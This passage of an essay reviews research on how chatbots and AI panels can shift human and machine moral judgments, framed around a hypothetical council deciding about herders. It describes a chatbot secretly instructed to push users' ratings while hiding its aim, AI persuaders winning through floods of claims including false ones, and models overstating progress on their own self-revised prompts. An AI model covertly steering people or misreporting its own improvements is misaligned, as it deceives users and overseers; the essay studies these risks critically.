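The 53 participants, recruited at the University of Hong Kong, were 23 years old on average. Each rated eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly, and in another, a teacher hits a sleeping student's hand with a ruler. After each rating, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. In four of the rounds, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the rating. In the four control rounds,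 a chatbot chatted about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

If a participant's first rating was above 5, the chatbot tried to make them more lenient, and if it was below 5, stricter. At exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. Its hidden instructions described it as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position" and told it never to reveal which way it was pushing. It was to use questions and comparisons, bringing up foreseeable harm and neglected alternatives to make someone stricter, and motives, pressure and the chance of putting things right to make someone more lenient.

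| Chatbot's aim | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| More lenient (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Stricter (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| None, harmless topic (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The first and third rows cover everyone who returned for the follow-up. The second covers only 26 people, because many participants never gave a rating below 5. The conversations had little consistent effect on how much punishment people thought the offender deserved.

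Teng and colleagues conclude that the chatbot changed core moral values and that the effect grew over the two weeks, but their design supports a weaker claim. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people rate again (regression to the mean). Teng and colleagues therefore compared the persuaded ratings with control ratings that had started on the same side of 5. Those control ratings hardly moved during the five minutes, so the immediate effect is probably real. Over the next two weeks, however, the control ratings that had started above 5 fell without any persuasion, while the persuaded ones stayed about where they were. The gap between them therefore narrowed, as one would expect if the chatbot's influence was fading.

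The control conversations also can't show that the hidden target mattered. Five minutes of careful discussion with a partner who had no target might make extreme ratings more moderate too. A better test would include a chatbot that discusses the act without trying to change the rating, and another that tries to move a 7 towards 9.

The evidence about awareness is indirect. After each round, participants rated how likeable and convincing the chatbot was, and the persuading chatbot got about the same ratings as the one that talked about pets. Teng and colleagues infer that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them, but nobody seems to have asked them. Someone could realize that a pleasant chatbot was making a case for leniency and still rate it just as likeable.

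The researchers had also chosen acts that people in an earlier test rated near the middle of the scale, to leave room for the ratings to change. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that a chatbot can replace convictions, but fairly good evidence that it can briefly shift lukewarm judgments, like those the council's members will have about the herders.

### Against champion debaters

A much larger study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), provides strong evidence that AI systems can move opinions in a chosen direction. It reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants, who held nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British public policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again.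 The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI system. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

The human persuaders had strong incentives. The debaters included four world champions. They voted on which positions to argue, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later returned for coaching, where they could practice against the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place.

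| Human persuaders | Shift compared with the control group (points) | Further shift from AI (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems probably won because they wrote more. They wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI systems write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims.

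Participants were bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up. This is more direct evidence about what people notice than the Hong Kong likeability ratings, but it concerns false claims, not hidden aims. A council therefore can't count on its members to notice the errors in a slanted briefing and reject it.

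The shifts mostly faded. When the researchers followed up 5 to 10 months later, the effect of the AI systems had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. The false survey answers in Strandberg's experiments also lost much of their influence within a week. The growing effect that Teng and colleagues report looks like the exception, and their sample was far smaller.

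But as with order effects, a binding vote can preserve a shift that would have faded. A chair who gives each member an AI adviser on the morning of the vote gets nearly the full 13-point shift. The fourth experiment shows that people act on fresh impressions. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 7 pence, and an AI system increased it by 21 pence. About four and a half months later, participants received another pound to divide, and the earlier persuasion, whether by canvassers or AI, had no detectable effect on what they gave.

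These experiments measured opinions about policies, plus one small donation, among paid volunteers who exchanged messages with strangers. They didn't measure changes in basic values. Each conversation had only one persuader. If a member heard from two equally capable AI advisers on opposite sides, their effects might largely cancel out, though the study didn't test this.

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that equal access might not be enough, because a company that builds the best systems can decide which positions those systems argue for. Someone who suspects this today can try a competitor's system, but after competition has ended, both of the member's advisers might come from the incumbent.

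### Choosing who talks to whom

An organizer can influence a group just by deciding who sits with whom. In 1960s research that Strandberg and colleagues cite, groups that discussed a question ended up with more extreme positions than their members had held on average beforehand. People who took part in a discussion moved further than people who only listened to a recording of one.

In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together about 60 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. The participants discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in small groups from their own city, and recorded their opinions privately before and after. The Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. Disagreement within the groups shrank, and the gap between the opinions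 of the two cities' participants grew.

All of this can happen with an honest organizer. When a group already leans one way, most of the arguments its members think of favor that side, so they hear new reasons for what they believed and few against it. They may also want to keep up with the others. Sunstein regards this as a common result of discussion among like-minded people. The Colorado experiment was small, but its results agree with the older research.

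Suppose that four of the council's eleven members want to cut off the herders. The chair forms two committees of three, each with two of the four, and the remaining five members form a third committee. Two of the three committees now begin with a majority against the herders, and discussion will probably strengthen those majorities. The full council then hears two reports out of three in favor of a position that only four members originally held. This could also happen by accident if members joined committees with their friends. If they did so at every revision, the charter might drift towards whatever the most close-knit committees favored.

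### Random selection and balanced briefings

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the Deliberative Poll, which takes many of these choices away from both the organizer and the participants. Researchers survey a random sample of the public, invite its members to discuss an issue for a weekend, and survey them again at the end. Advocates of the competing positions check the briefing materials for balance. Organizers assign participants to small groups at random, trained moderators keep any one person from taking over, and experts who disagree answer questions from the whole assembly. The participants don't have to reach agreement, and they fill in the final questionnaire privately.

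*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) analyzes a 2019 poll that gathered more than 500 American voters. Compared with a control group that stayed at home, Democrats and Republicans who took part moved closer on many divisive questions and came to dislike each other less. The opposite happened in Colorado, where the groups were like-minded and had no balanced materials.

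*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* reports that a year after the weekend, participants still differed from the control group in how they intended to vote and how they actually voted, and it attributes this to greater engagement with politics. The weekend's effects may have been more durable than those of the short text chats, perhaps because of its length or the company of other people. This is encouraging if the weekend improved the participants' judgment, but if someone had slanted it, the slant would presumably have lasted too.

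A participant in such a poll receives an invitation, reads the briefing, talks to people over dinner and takes part in the formal discussions. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010), in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, isolated the effect of the formal discussions in a poll around New Haven, Connecticut. Half of the participants discussed whether towns should share tax revenue and then whether to expand the local airport, and the other half discussed the issues in the opposite order. Partway through, each half had discussed an issue that the other had not, though all had received the same invitation and briefing.

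According to J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, the formal discussions caused most of the change in opinion on revenue sharing, which few people had thought about before, but had a smaller effect on opinions about the airport, which local people had already argued over. Other Deliberative Polls show the same pattern. So the design of the discussions matters most on unfamiliar questions, where order and early opinions also had the most influence. The experiment doesn't show that an organizer could have chosen which way people moved, and it was fairly small, with 133 participants.

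### Can someone capture the process?

Shapiro (2017), in *Collusion in Restraint of Democracy*, argues that safeguards like Fishkin's don't solve the main problem. He distinguishes deliberation, in which people look for agreement, from argument, in which each side tries to win. Deliberation needs good faith, which rules can't produce. When something important is at stake, people will start to bargain, and rules that reward agreement give the most power to whoever is most willing to hold out. Jurors who must reach a unanimous verdict may discuss the evidence carefully, or one stubborn juror with time to spare may wear down eleven who want to go home. Similarly, small parties extract concessions from coalition governments, and American senators can block bills that a majority supports.

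Shapiro fears that wealthy people with intense preferences will use such rules to get what they want. In his view, nobody has a strong reason to pay attention to Deliberative Polls and citizens' juries because they only advise, but if they had the power to decide, they would become worth capturing. His example is the British House of Lords, which he thinks deliberated best after it lost most of its real powers in 1911 and became more partisan after reforms in 1999 gave it more legitimacy.

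Shapiro would rather have two strong parties compete for power, each with a program that voters can hold it to. Council members could form parties, but the herders would gain little unless they could vote, and even then they would be a small minority. Shapiro wants political rules to reflect how many people want something, not how strongly they want it. He has good reasons, including that Southern whites opposed Reconstruction after the American Civil War more intensely than most voters supported it. But the herders are few and care intensely, so a rule that counts only numbers would leave them dependent on the majority's sympathy.

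Defenders of deliberation can answer part of this. The stubborn juror has power because the jury must agree. *Deliberative Distortions* points out that deliberation, in the sense of seriously weighing the merits, doesn't require consensus or even a collective decision. A participant in a Deliberative Poll who refuses to budge affects only her own questionnaire. Random selection also prevents a lobby from sending its own delegates, and moderators limit how much a loud participant can talk.

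The evidence on these safeguards is fairly good. *Deliberative Distortions* examined 21 Deliberative Polls for three common complaints about group discussion: that opinions become uniform, that groups move to extremes, and that socially advantaged participants pull everyone towards their views. It found no strong or regular pattern of any of these. Fishkin co-wrote it, so a critic might want confirmation from someone with less at stake. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* (Esterling, Fung and Lee, 2019) provides some. It analyzed a large event where organizers randomly assigned people to groups to discuss American fiscal policy. Participants influenced one another, but the groups didn't become more extreme in the way the Colorado groups did.

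Random selection does not guarantee representative participants, because people choose whether to attend. In the New Haven poll, J-PAL counts 133 participants from an interview sample of 1,032, or about 13 percent. People who give up a weekend to discuss local taxes probably care more about politics than those who stay at home. Researchers can correct for differences they have measured between the two groups, but not for those they did not measure.

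More seriously, the safeguards have mostly been used by organizers who wanted them to work. None of these studies put someone in charge who secretly wanted a particular result. A lobby also had little to gain by capturing polls that only gave advice, so their good record doesn't resolve Shapiro's worry about bodies with real power. *Deliberative Distortions* notes that some polls have influenced later decisions, which weakens his claim that nobody has reason to listen. But it also acknowledges that adding a collective decision may change how the discussion goes.

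An organizer can also follow every rule and still choose the topic. Suppose the council holds a Deliberative Poll on how quickly the AI systems should stop helping the herders. The briefing fairly presents the case for five years and the case for twenty, and the moderators are excellent, but nobody asks whether the help should stop at all. Advocates for the herders would object if they had a seat on the group that checks the briefing, so who controls that group matters more than how well the moderators are trained. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, which defends the method, accepts that the claim that conditions are good "must be continually interrogated". Where competition has ended, it's unclear who would question that claim, since the incumbent may also appoint the people who check.

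### An AI system as mediator

Moderators are expensive, and each can handle only a few people at a time. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues trained an AI system to do part of the job, which they describe in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024). Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question. The system drafts many possible group statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and presents the one that wins a simulated vote. The members criticize this statement, and the system revises it.

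In experiments with 5,734 participants, people preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators about 56 percent of the time and rated the system's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. Group members tended to hold more similar views after the process. The successful statements gave weight to dissenting opinions while respecting the majority's position. The results held up in a virtual citizens' assembly that was demographically representative of the British population.

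A preference of 56 percent is a modest lead, and the human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals. The more interesting result for the council is that people's views converged. The members communicated only through the system, so they learned about one another's positions only from text it had written. They may have come together because the text showed them what they really had in common. Or they may have moved towards a fluent statement that most of them could accept, in which case a different acceptable statement would have moved them somewhere else. We can't tell which explanation is right from an impression that the text was unbiased, because people in the persuasion experiments were poor at detecting false claims.

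Tessler and colleagues trained their mediator to find statements that the group would endorse, and members could reject what it wrote, which limits how far it could push them. The mediator would still have some freedom. Suppose twenty different statements about the herders would each satisfy nine of the council's eleven members, but some continue the help for five years and others for thirty. The mediator decides how long the help lasts when it chooses which statement to present, and all nine members can truthfully report that the statement reflects their views. They could ask to see several of the twenty or, if there is another developer, have its mediator work on the same opinions and compare the results.

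## Experiments with AI systems that debate moral questions

A mediator drafts statements for people who have already formed opinions. AI systems could also deliberate themselves, and several could argue over the herders and report a verdict to the council. Researchers have begun to run such debates, and have also let AI systems talk freely with copies of themselves and rewrite their own statements of values. Developers have since released successors to nearly all the models in these experiments, so the exact figures may not hold for later systems. The experiments are more useful for learning which features of a debate can change its outcome.

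### Speaking at once and speaking in turn

In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) ran more than 30,000 debates about posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose the 1,000 posts that had most divided the forum's commenters. Three models, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, had to choose one of five verdicts: the post's author is at fault, the other party is, both are, neither is, or the post leaves out too much to say. The researchers instructed the models to prioritize reaching the correct verdict and not to change their answer just to reach agreement.

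Sachdeva and van Nuenen compared two debate formats. In the simultaneous format, two models each give a verdict and reasons without seeing the other's. If they disagree, each reads the other's answer and replies, for up to four rounds. In the sequential format, the models speak in a fixed order, so a later speaker reads the earlier verdicts before giving its own first verdict.

In the simultaneous format, the models agreed immediately on half to two-thirds of the posts. The table shows the results for the whole debate.

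| Pair | First model changed its opening verdict | Second model changed its opening verdict | Never agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Claude | 3.1% | 28.2% | 9.4% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 0.6% | 41.2% | 17.4% |
| Claude and Gemini | 34.1% | 33.3% | 11.5% |

GPT-4.1 and Gemini disagreed at first but then reached agreement on 290 posts. GPT-4.1 changed its opening verdict on only six posts in all, so at least 284 of those agreements were on the verdict it started with. It was also the most lenient model, clearing the author in about 80 percent of its opening verdicts, compared with a little over half for the other two. Gemini blamed the author in about a third of its opening verdicts. Debating with GPT-4.1 therefore moved the joint verdicts towards leniency.

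The models' reasons also became more alike. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labeled the values in each explanation, such as honest communication or empathy. The overlap between the two models' values grew by 30 to 60 percent in debates where they disagreed at first and then agreed, and by 6 to 17 percent in debates where they never agreed. After changing a verdict, Claude and Gemini often took up GPT-4.1's appeals to personal liberty. The transcripts would look much the same whether those appeals persuaded them or they adopted the verdict first and then the reasons that usually go with it.

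Results from the sequential format make it hard to believe that GPT-4.1 held firm because it had the better arguments. When Claude spoke first and GPT-4.1 second, they agreed in the first round on nearly 90 percent of the posts, compared with 66 percent when neither could see the other's answer. GPT-4.1 must therefore have gone along with many verdicts that it would not have reached alone. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude second, first-round agreement was only 40 percent. Reading GPT-4.1's verdict seems, if anything, to have made Claude less likely to share it. Gemini followed whichever model spoke before it about 90 percent of the time.

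When all three models spoke in turn, nearly every debate ended in agreement, but the speaking order affected the verdicts. With GPT-4.1 first and Claude last, the group cleared the author in more than 70 percent of the debates. That tilt disappeared when Claude spoke second. Someone could therefore influence an AI panel's verdicts just by choosing the speaking order.

### Inertia and conformity

Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to separate two tendencies. Inertia is a model's tendency to repeat its own last verdict, and conformity is its tendency to give a verdict that others have already given. Each possible verdict v gets a score:

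score(v) = preference + case + α · own + γ₁ · earlier + γ₂ · current

- preference: how much the model favors v across all posts
- case: how strongly this particular post invites v
- own: 1 if the model gave v in the previous round, otherwise 0
- earlier: how many times v came up in previous rounds
- current: how many speakers have already given v in this round

The probability of a verdict is proportional to e raised to its score. Adding α to the score therefore multiplies the verdict's odds by e to the power α, and the other two factors work the same way. The fitted multipliers were:

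| Model | Own last verdict | Each mention in earlier rounds | Each mention earlier in this round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.3 | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8 | 1.0 | 5.2 |

If GPT-4.1 would normally have a 20 percent chance of saying that both parties are at fault, that chance would rise to about 70 percent when one speaker has just said so in the same round. From the same starting point, Gemini's chance would rise to about 57 percent, and Claude's would hardly change.

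This explains how GPT-4.1 could be the firmest model in the simultaneous format and the most compliant in the sequential one. In the simultaneous format, it always gave its own verdict before it read the other model's, which it saw only as part of an earlier round, and earlier rounds had little influence. When it spoke second in the sequential format, it read the other model's verdict from the current round before it had given its own.

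In a follow-up, DeepSeek-V3.2 was as reluctant to revise as GPT-4.1 and cleared the author even more often, in 91 percent of posts. But its odds of giving a verdict roughly halved when an earlier speaker in the same round had given the same one. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, failed to reach agreement in about 30 percent of its debates, roughly twice as often as a larger version, even though it revised its verdicts more than any other model.

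Gemini's verdicts also changed before it had seen any other model's answer. It cleared the author in about 27 percent of posts when it judged them alone, and in about 51 percent in the opening round of a simultaneous debate. The verdicts of GPT-4.1 and Claude shifted much less. Sachdeva and van Nuenen think Gemini was more sensitive than the others to instructions written for a debate.

### Instructions to agree or to win

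Sachdeva and van Nuenen next changed the instructions for the simultaneous debates. When they told the models to value agreement as highly as correctness, all three revised more often. GPT-4.1 increased its rate the most but remained the least flexible. Sachdeva and van Nuenen write that agreement did not become more common, but their figures show that it did in both pairs that included GPT-4.1. The share of debates without agreement fell from 9.4 to 6.2 percent with Claude, and from 17.4 to 7.3 percent with Gemini. It rose slightly when Claude and Gemini debated each other.

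When the models were instructed to focus on convincing their opponents, the share of debates that ended without agreement rose to between 15 and 24 percent. In another test, models instructed to emphasize empathy appealed to it 29 to 95 percent more often, but their willingness to revise their positions hardly changed.

If the council's AI panel reports that its members agree on the herders, the council should therefore ask what the instructions said about agreement. Someone who wanted a unanimous report could make one more likely by adding a reasonable-looking sentence to the instructions. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each debate only once, so the debate about a single post might end differently if repeated, but averages over 1,000 posts should be fairly stable.

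### A study that found no order effect

A few months earlier, *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, June 2025) had reported no significant effect of speaking order. It tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B on 131 disputed quarrels about relationships from the same forum. Each debater played a character with a particular age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. One might be a young, middle-class Brazilian woman with left-libertarian views.

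Liu and colleagues first asked each character alone who was to blame, on a scale from 1 (strongly the author) to 5 (strongly the others). They then paired characters who disagreed and had them debate in turns for up to five rounds. When they repeated the debates with the speaking order reversed, neither the models' confidence nor the rate of agreement changed significantly.

The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the experiments measured different things. Liu and colleagues' test of speaking order measured how often the debaters agreed and how confident they were, but not which side prevailed. If the first speaker won every debate, reversing the order would reverse every verdict but leave the agreement rate at 100 percent.

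Liu and colleagues' debaters had also stated opinions before the first speech. In the fitted model, GPT-4.1's own last verdict multiplies the odds that it gives that verdict again by 8.3, and a new verdict from another speaker multiplies the odds that it adopts that one by 9.2, so the two influences nearly cancel when the verdicts differ. The order effect was large when the second speaker had not yet taken a position, a situation their design excluded. Both speakers in each of their debates also appear to have run on the same model. If so, reversing the order changed which character went first but could not put a compliant model after a firm one, as swapping GPT-4.1 and Claude did.

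Liu and colleagues did find other signs of path dependence. Reversing the order of the two possible answers moved Llama 4 Maverick's average rating from 2.71, which leans towards blaming the author, to a neutral 3.05. GPT-4o's average moved only from 2.72 to 2.59. Perspective had a much larger effect. GPT-4o's average was 3.30 when it was asked to imagine being the author and 1.82 when it was asked to imagine being the author's opponent. If a council asks its AI adviser to put itself in the herders' place, that request will probably determine part of the answer.

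The models also became more confident as the debates went on, whether or not they changed their ratings. Rising confidence is therefore poor evidence that the arguments were good.

The council could require every AI adviser to write down a verdict before reading anyone else's. That would remove the advantage of speaking first, but it would also recreate the simultaneous format, in which the final verdict tends to be that of the model that revises least. Neither experiment varied the order of the cases, which affected the philosophers' verdicts on trolley problems.

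### Two copies of a model in conversation

Debates have a question and a time limit, but reflection over decades might look more like an open conversation. It matters whether that conversation wanders at random or keeps heading for the same place, because in the simple model of drift, accidental changes partly cancel while a steady push adds up in full.

The best-known evidence comes from Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing. When two copies of Claude talked to each other without a task, they tended to reach what Anthropic called a "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state that a process tends to reach from many starting points. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, report that more than 90 percent of conversations moved from philosophical exploration to mutual gratitude and then to a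 near-wordless exchange of symbols. One explanation they mention, from the blogger Scott Alexander, is that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of its partner's warmth, and the small increases compound.

Some newer models also reach the blissful state. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, November 2026) reports 60-message conversations between copies of seven models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the state within the first half, while Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly didn't. The tendency therefore appears in models from several developers, and it varies among Anthropic's own models.

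Ko and Geiping (June 2026) looked for attractors in conversations about 20 controversial policy questions. They converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers, so that replies with similar wording and meaning lie close together, and then subtracted the average for the topic. Conversations between copies of the same model started in the same region as those of other models but ended in a region specific to that model. This also happened when the copies were not assigned sides to defend, and repeated runs ended in much the same regions.

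This measure mixes opinions with style, since a model that constantly comments on the conversation occupies its own region whatever it thinks about the policy. Ko and Geiping therefore also asked the models to rate their support for each proposal from 1 to 5 after every turn. Without assigned sides, the models settled at different levels, with Grok 4.1 more supportive than the rest and Claude Haiku below the midpoint. Unlike the like-minded groups in Colorado, they did not become steadily more extreme.

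When different models talked to each other, some shifted more than others. Ko and Geiping scored each model 0 if it ended where it would have after talking to its own copy, and 1 if it ended where its partner would have after talking to the partner's own copy. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 0.27. Models that talked to Claude Haiku began commenting on the conversation as it does, and several models that praise their partners drew more praise from others. On average, two different models ended about 24 percent closer together than they would have after talking to their own copies. A mixed panel therefore keeps much of its diversity, but some members influence the result more than others.

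### Shared directions

Lopez-Sola and colleagues also tested whether conversation changes what models claim to believe. They gave six models a questionnaire about human nature, knowledge and morality, once without any conversation and once after a long conversation with a copy. After the conversations, the models more often endorsed moral relativism, the view that no moral standard holds for everyone. They also more often chose the answers that truth is relative and that nature is conscious. Several models shifted in the same directions, even in conversations that never reached the blissful state. The opening instructions alone changed fewer answers.

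This looks like drift toward relativism, which nobody had chosen as a goal or asked the models to examine. If councils revised a charter through such conversations, each round might push it slightly further that way, which in the case of the herders would probably favor leaving them alone. Comparing many reflections by the same model would not reveal the push, because they would all share the error.

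The size and meaning of the effect are uncertain. Psychologists designed the questionnaire for people, and a model's answers may be a poor guide to how it would act. Each model took the questionnaire after only one of its conversations. In a separate test with DeepSeek V4 Flash, a conversation about arithmetic also made the model harder to trick into giving harmful answers, so some effects of dialogue may depend little on what the copies discuss.

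A one-sentence instruction could shift the answers too. When the entire instruction was "You are a tax accountant", the models moved towards a human-centered view of the natural world and greater acceptance of hierarchy. An administrator who assigned that role for an unrelated reason would have influenced the models' opinion of the herders without knowing it.

Whoever selects the models can exploit these effects deliberately. An incumbent could let copies of several models talk, see which views each model settles on, and appoint the one whose views the incumbent prefers. The later discussion could be completely honest, so an auditor would find no false briefings or hidden instructions. Including models from several developers would make this harder, although the incumbent could still favor the models that influence their partners most.

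### Conventions in larger populations

A society of AI systems would have many more than two members. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli studied larger groups in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025). Their agents met in pairs and earned a reward when both chose the same name from a list. Whole populations came to use one name without central coordination. They could favor particular names even when individual agents, tested alone, had no preference. A large enough minority that always used a different name could overturn the convention.

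The bias is the more worrying finding for a council that screens its advisers one at a time, since the group could be biased even if every adviser passed. The committed minority resembles a lobby that never gives way. Shapiro feared that such a lobby would have too much power under rules that reward agreement. But names are arbitrary, and the agents gained by matching each other whichever name they used. Someone who thinks cutting off the herders is wrong has a moral reason to resist the majority, unlike an agent choosing names.

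Conversation changed simulated people's values much less in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, a September 2026 study in which models played characters based on real answers to the World Values Survey. With GPT-4o, only 1.9 percent of the characters changed their value position between their first two conversations and their full history, on the stricter of two measures. Yet many characters with moderate values ended up with more traditional ones that put security first. The drift measure starts with the first two conversations, so it would miss a change that happened as soon as the model took on the role. A council that uses AI delegates to speak for absent people should check at the outset whether the delegates represent those people correctly, because watching for later changes won't catch this error.

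### Models that rewrite their own instructions

The council's charter would probably reach its AI systems partly as a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before every conversation. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, November 2026), six models wrote and revised their own system prompts. Each started with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, tested it in conversations with a copy of itself, and then either adopted it or declared that it had finished. The goal was to produce a better version of the model in some runs, a happier version in others, and was left open in the rest. Each model did three runs for each goal, 54 in all.

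The models differed greatly in when they stopped. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished in all 18 of their runs, usually after a few revisions. GPT-4o finished in one of nine, and when Stroganov let one of its runs continue through 101 versions, it never stopped. In one revision, GPT-4o called the new version a "remarkable evolution", although it had mostly swapped adjectives and section titles, such as "Dynamic" for "Adaptive".

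Stroganov checked a sample of the revisions by generating answers to the same question under the old and new prompts, then asking the model which of the two unlabeled answers was better. For GPT-4o, none of the 20 revisions produced a reliable preference. GPT-5.1 preferred the older prompt's answers in eight comparisons and the newer prompt's in three, with seven undecided. Because each model judged its own revisions, the test shows only that the models couldn't confirm their own claims of progress. That is still a serious problem for a council whose AI drafters attach a confident rationale to each new charter.

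The content of the prompts was more stable than their wording. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most runs of every model, usually from the first version onwards, and no model adopted deception or power as a value. Final prompts from the same model shared somewhat more values than those from different models. Stroganov also asked the five models he could still test about their values directly, without any revision, and each model's answers were closer to its own final prompts than to any other model's. Self-revision seems mostly to have recorded values the models already had from training. This is reassuring if the training was good, but it gives little reason to expect a model to find and correct a bad value by reflecting alone.

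Some values disappeared in 22 of the 54 runs, where a later version dropped all the vocabulary for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty that an earlier version had included. The goal also mattered. When the instructions asked for a better model, 99 percent of the prompts mentioned the user, but only 31 percent did when they asked for a happier one.

In one of the runs about happiness, Gemini 3 Pro's revisions went in circles. It called itself the Weaver, then the Gardener because a finished tapestry cannot grow, then the Resonator because a gardener carries too much responsibility. It returned to the same few characters every four or five versions. Each time, it made a sensible criticism of the previous version, much as a majority supports each amendment in McKelvey's voting cycles. A council that looked only at the latest revision would see an improvement every time.

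*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, also from November 2026, tested whether revision narrows the differences between starting points. It gave programming agents different statements of values, such as openness or conservation, and compared their scores on a set of programming problems. When the agents could also rewrite their values, the spread in scores shrank to about a third of its size. The agents that started with openness, which had worked best, did worse, and those that started with conservation did better. The results show that revision can remove a useful value as well as a harmful one, though similar scores don't prove that the agents ended up with the same values.

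Stroganov's shortest prompt came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which cut its own instructions over six versions from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." It reasoned that values produce behavior without instructions for applying them, and it found no loss of ability in about 15 test scenarios. The eight words no longer mention helpfulness or uncertainty. The same model wrote every version and ran every test, so its training could supply whatever the text left out. A different model given only the eight words would have to guess what the longer prompt had said.

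## Historical evidence on competition as a check

Experiments on people and AI systems last hours or months, but a society's values drift over generations, so evidence about that drift has to come from history. Some societies have revised their values while facing dangerous neighbors, and others during long periods of safety. If rivals keep values sound, the threatened societies should have ended up with sounder values.

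### How much bad deliberation might cost

The comments under Christiano's post on decoupling contain the clearest version of the dispute. Christiano calls competition a "sanity-check" on deliberation, though neither a robust nor an optimal one. He guesses that humanity will lose about 10 percent of the future's potential value through easy failures of deliberation, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, and that pressure from rivals might halve this loss. He expects hard failures to take another 10 percent and thinks rivals wouldn't prevent most of them. Wei Dai thinks the total loss is easily more than half.

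On Christiano's figures, the competitive check is worth about 5 percent of the future's value. Dai gave no separate figure, but he suspects human deliberation got as far as it has only because of competition, which would make the check worth far more.

Dai and Christiano are both guessing, and simple arithmetic shows how they could disagree so widely. Suppose that in any century a sound community has a 10 percent chance of going badly wrong, and one that has gone wrong has a 30 percent chance of recovering. In the long run, three-quarters of communities will be sound at any given time. If the chance of recovery is only 3 percent, fewer than a quarter will be. Dai asked Christiano why he expects nearly everyone to "snap out of" bad ideas eventually, and whether he knows of a mechanism that would make them do so.

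Christiano sees little historical evidence for permanent backsliding, and notes that violence or insecure property seems to play a part in many cases where societies did backslide. Dai admits he has no direct evidence either, since nobody can see the far future. He points instead to people around him who weigh an argument by the speaker's race or sex, and to friends who became certain that hacked voting machines had decided the 2020 American election. These examples show that people reason badly today, but not that they reason worse than earlier generations did.

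Christiano also raised a case that might favor Dai. Communist China perhaps changed course only because its policies failed physically. The famine after the Great Leap Forward killed tens of millions of people around 1960, and the government didn't let families farm for themselves again on a large scale until about twenty years later. Harvests did at least as much as foreign rivals to discredit collective farming. If a council had no rivals and its machines fed everyone regardless of what it believed, neither competition nor bad harvests would correct its mistakes.

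Dai's main historical claim is that today's standards of evidence and argument came from the European Enlightenment and spread mostly through rivalry. European powers conquered some societies, and others adopted the standards to avoid conquest and catch up with European living standards.

### Beliefs as clothing

Dai's explanation of how standards decay comes from Hanson's comparison of beliefs to clothes. *Are Beliefs Like Clothes?* argues that both have a practical use and a social one. The practical use should dominate when mistakes hurt the person who makes them and few people are watching, as in a small engineering project. The social use should dominate when many people are watching and mistakes do the believer little harm, as with opinions about national elections or abstract philosophy. *Belief Signaling* quotes Hanson's 2009 version, in which people dress for warmth in harsh weather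 and for looks in mild weather.

Dai thinks that as fashions in belief changed, some groups happened upon good ways of reasoning and then spread their influence through competition. Without competition, fashions would keep changing, but nothing would favor the groups that reason well.

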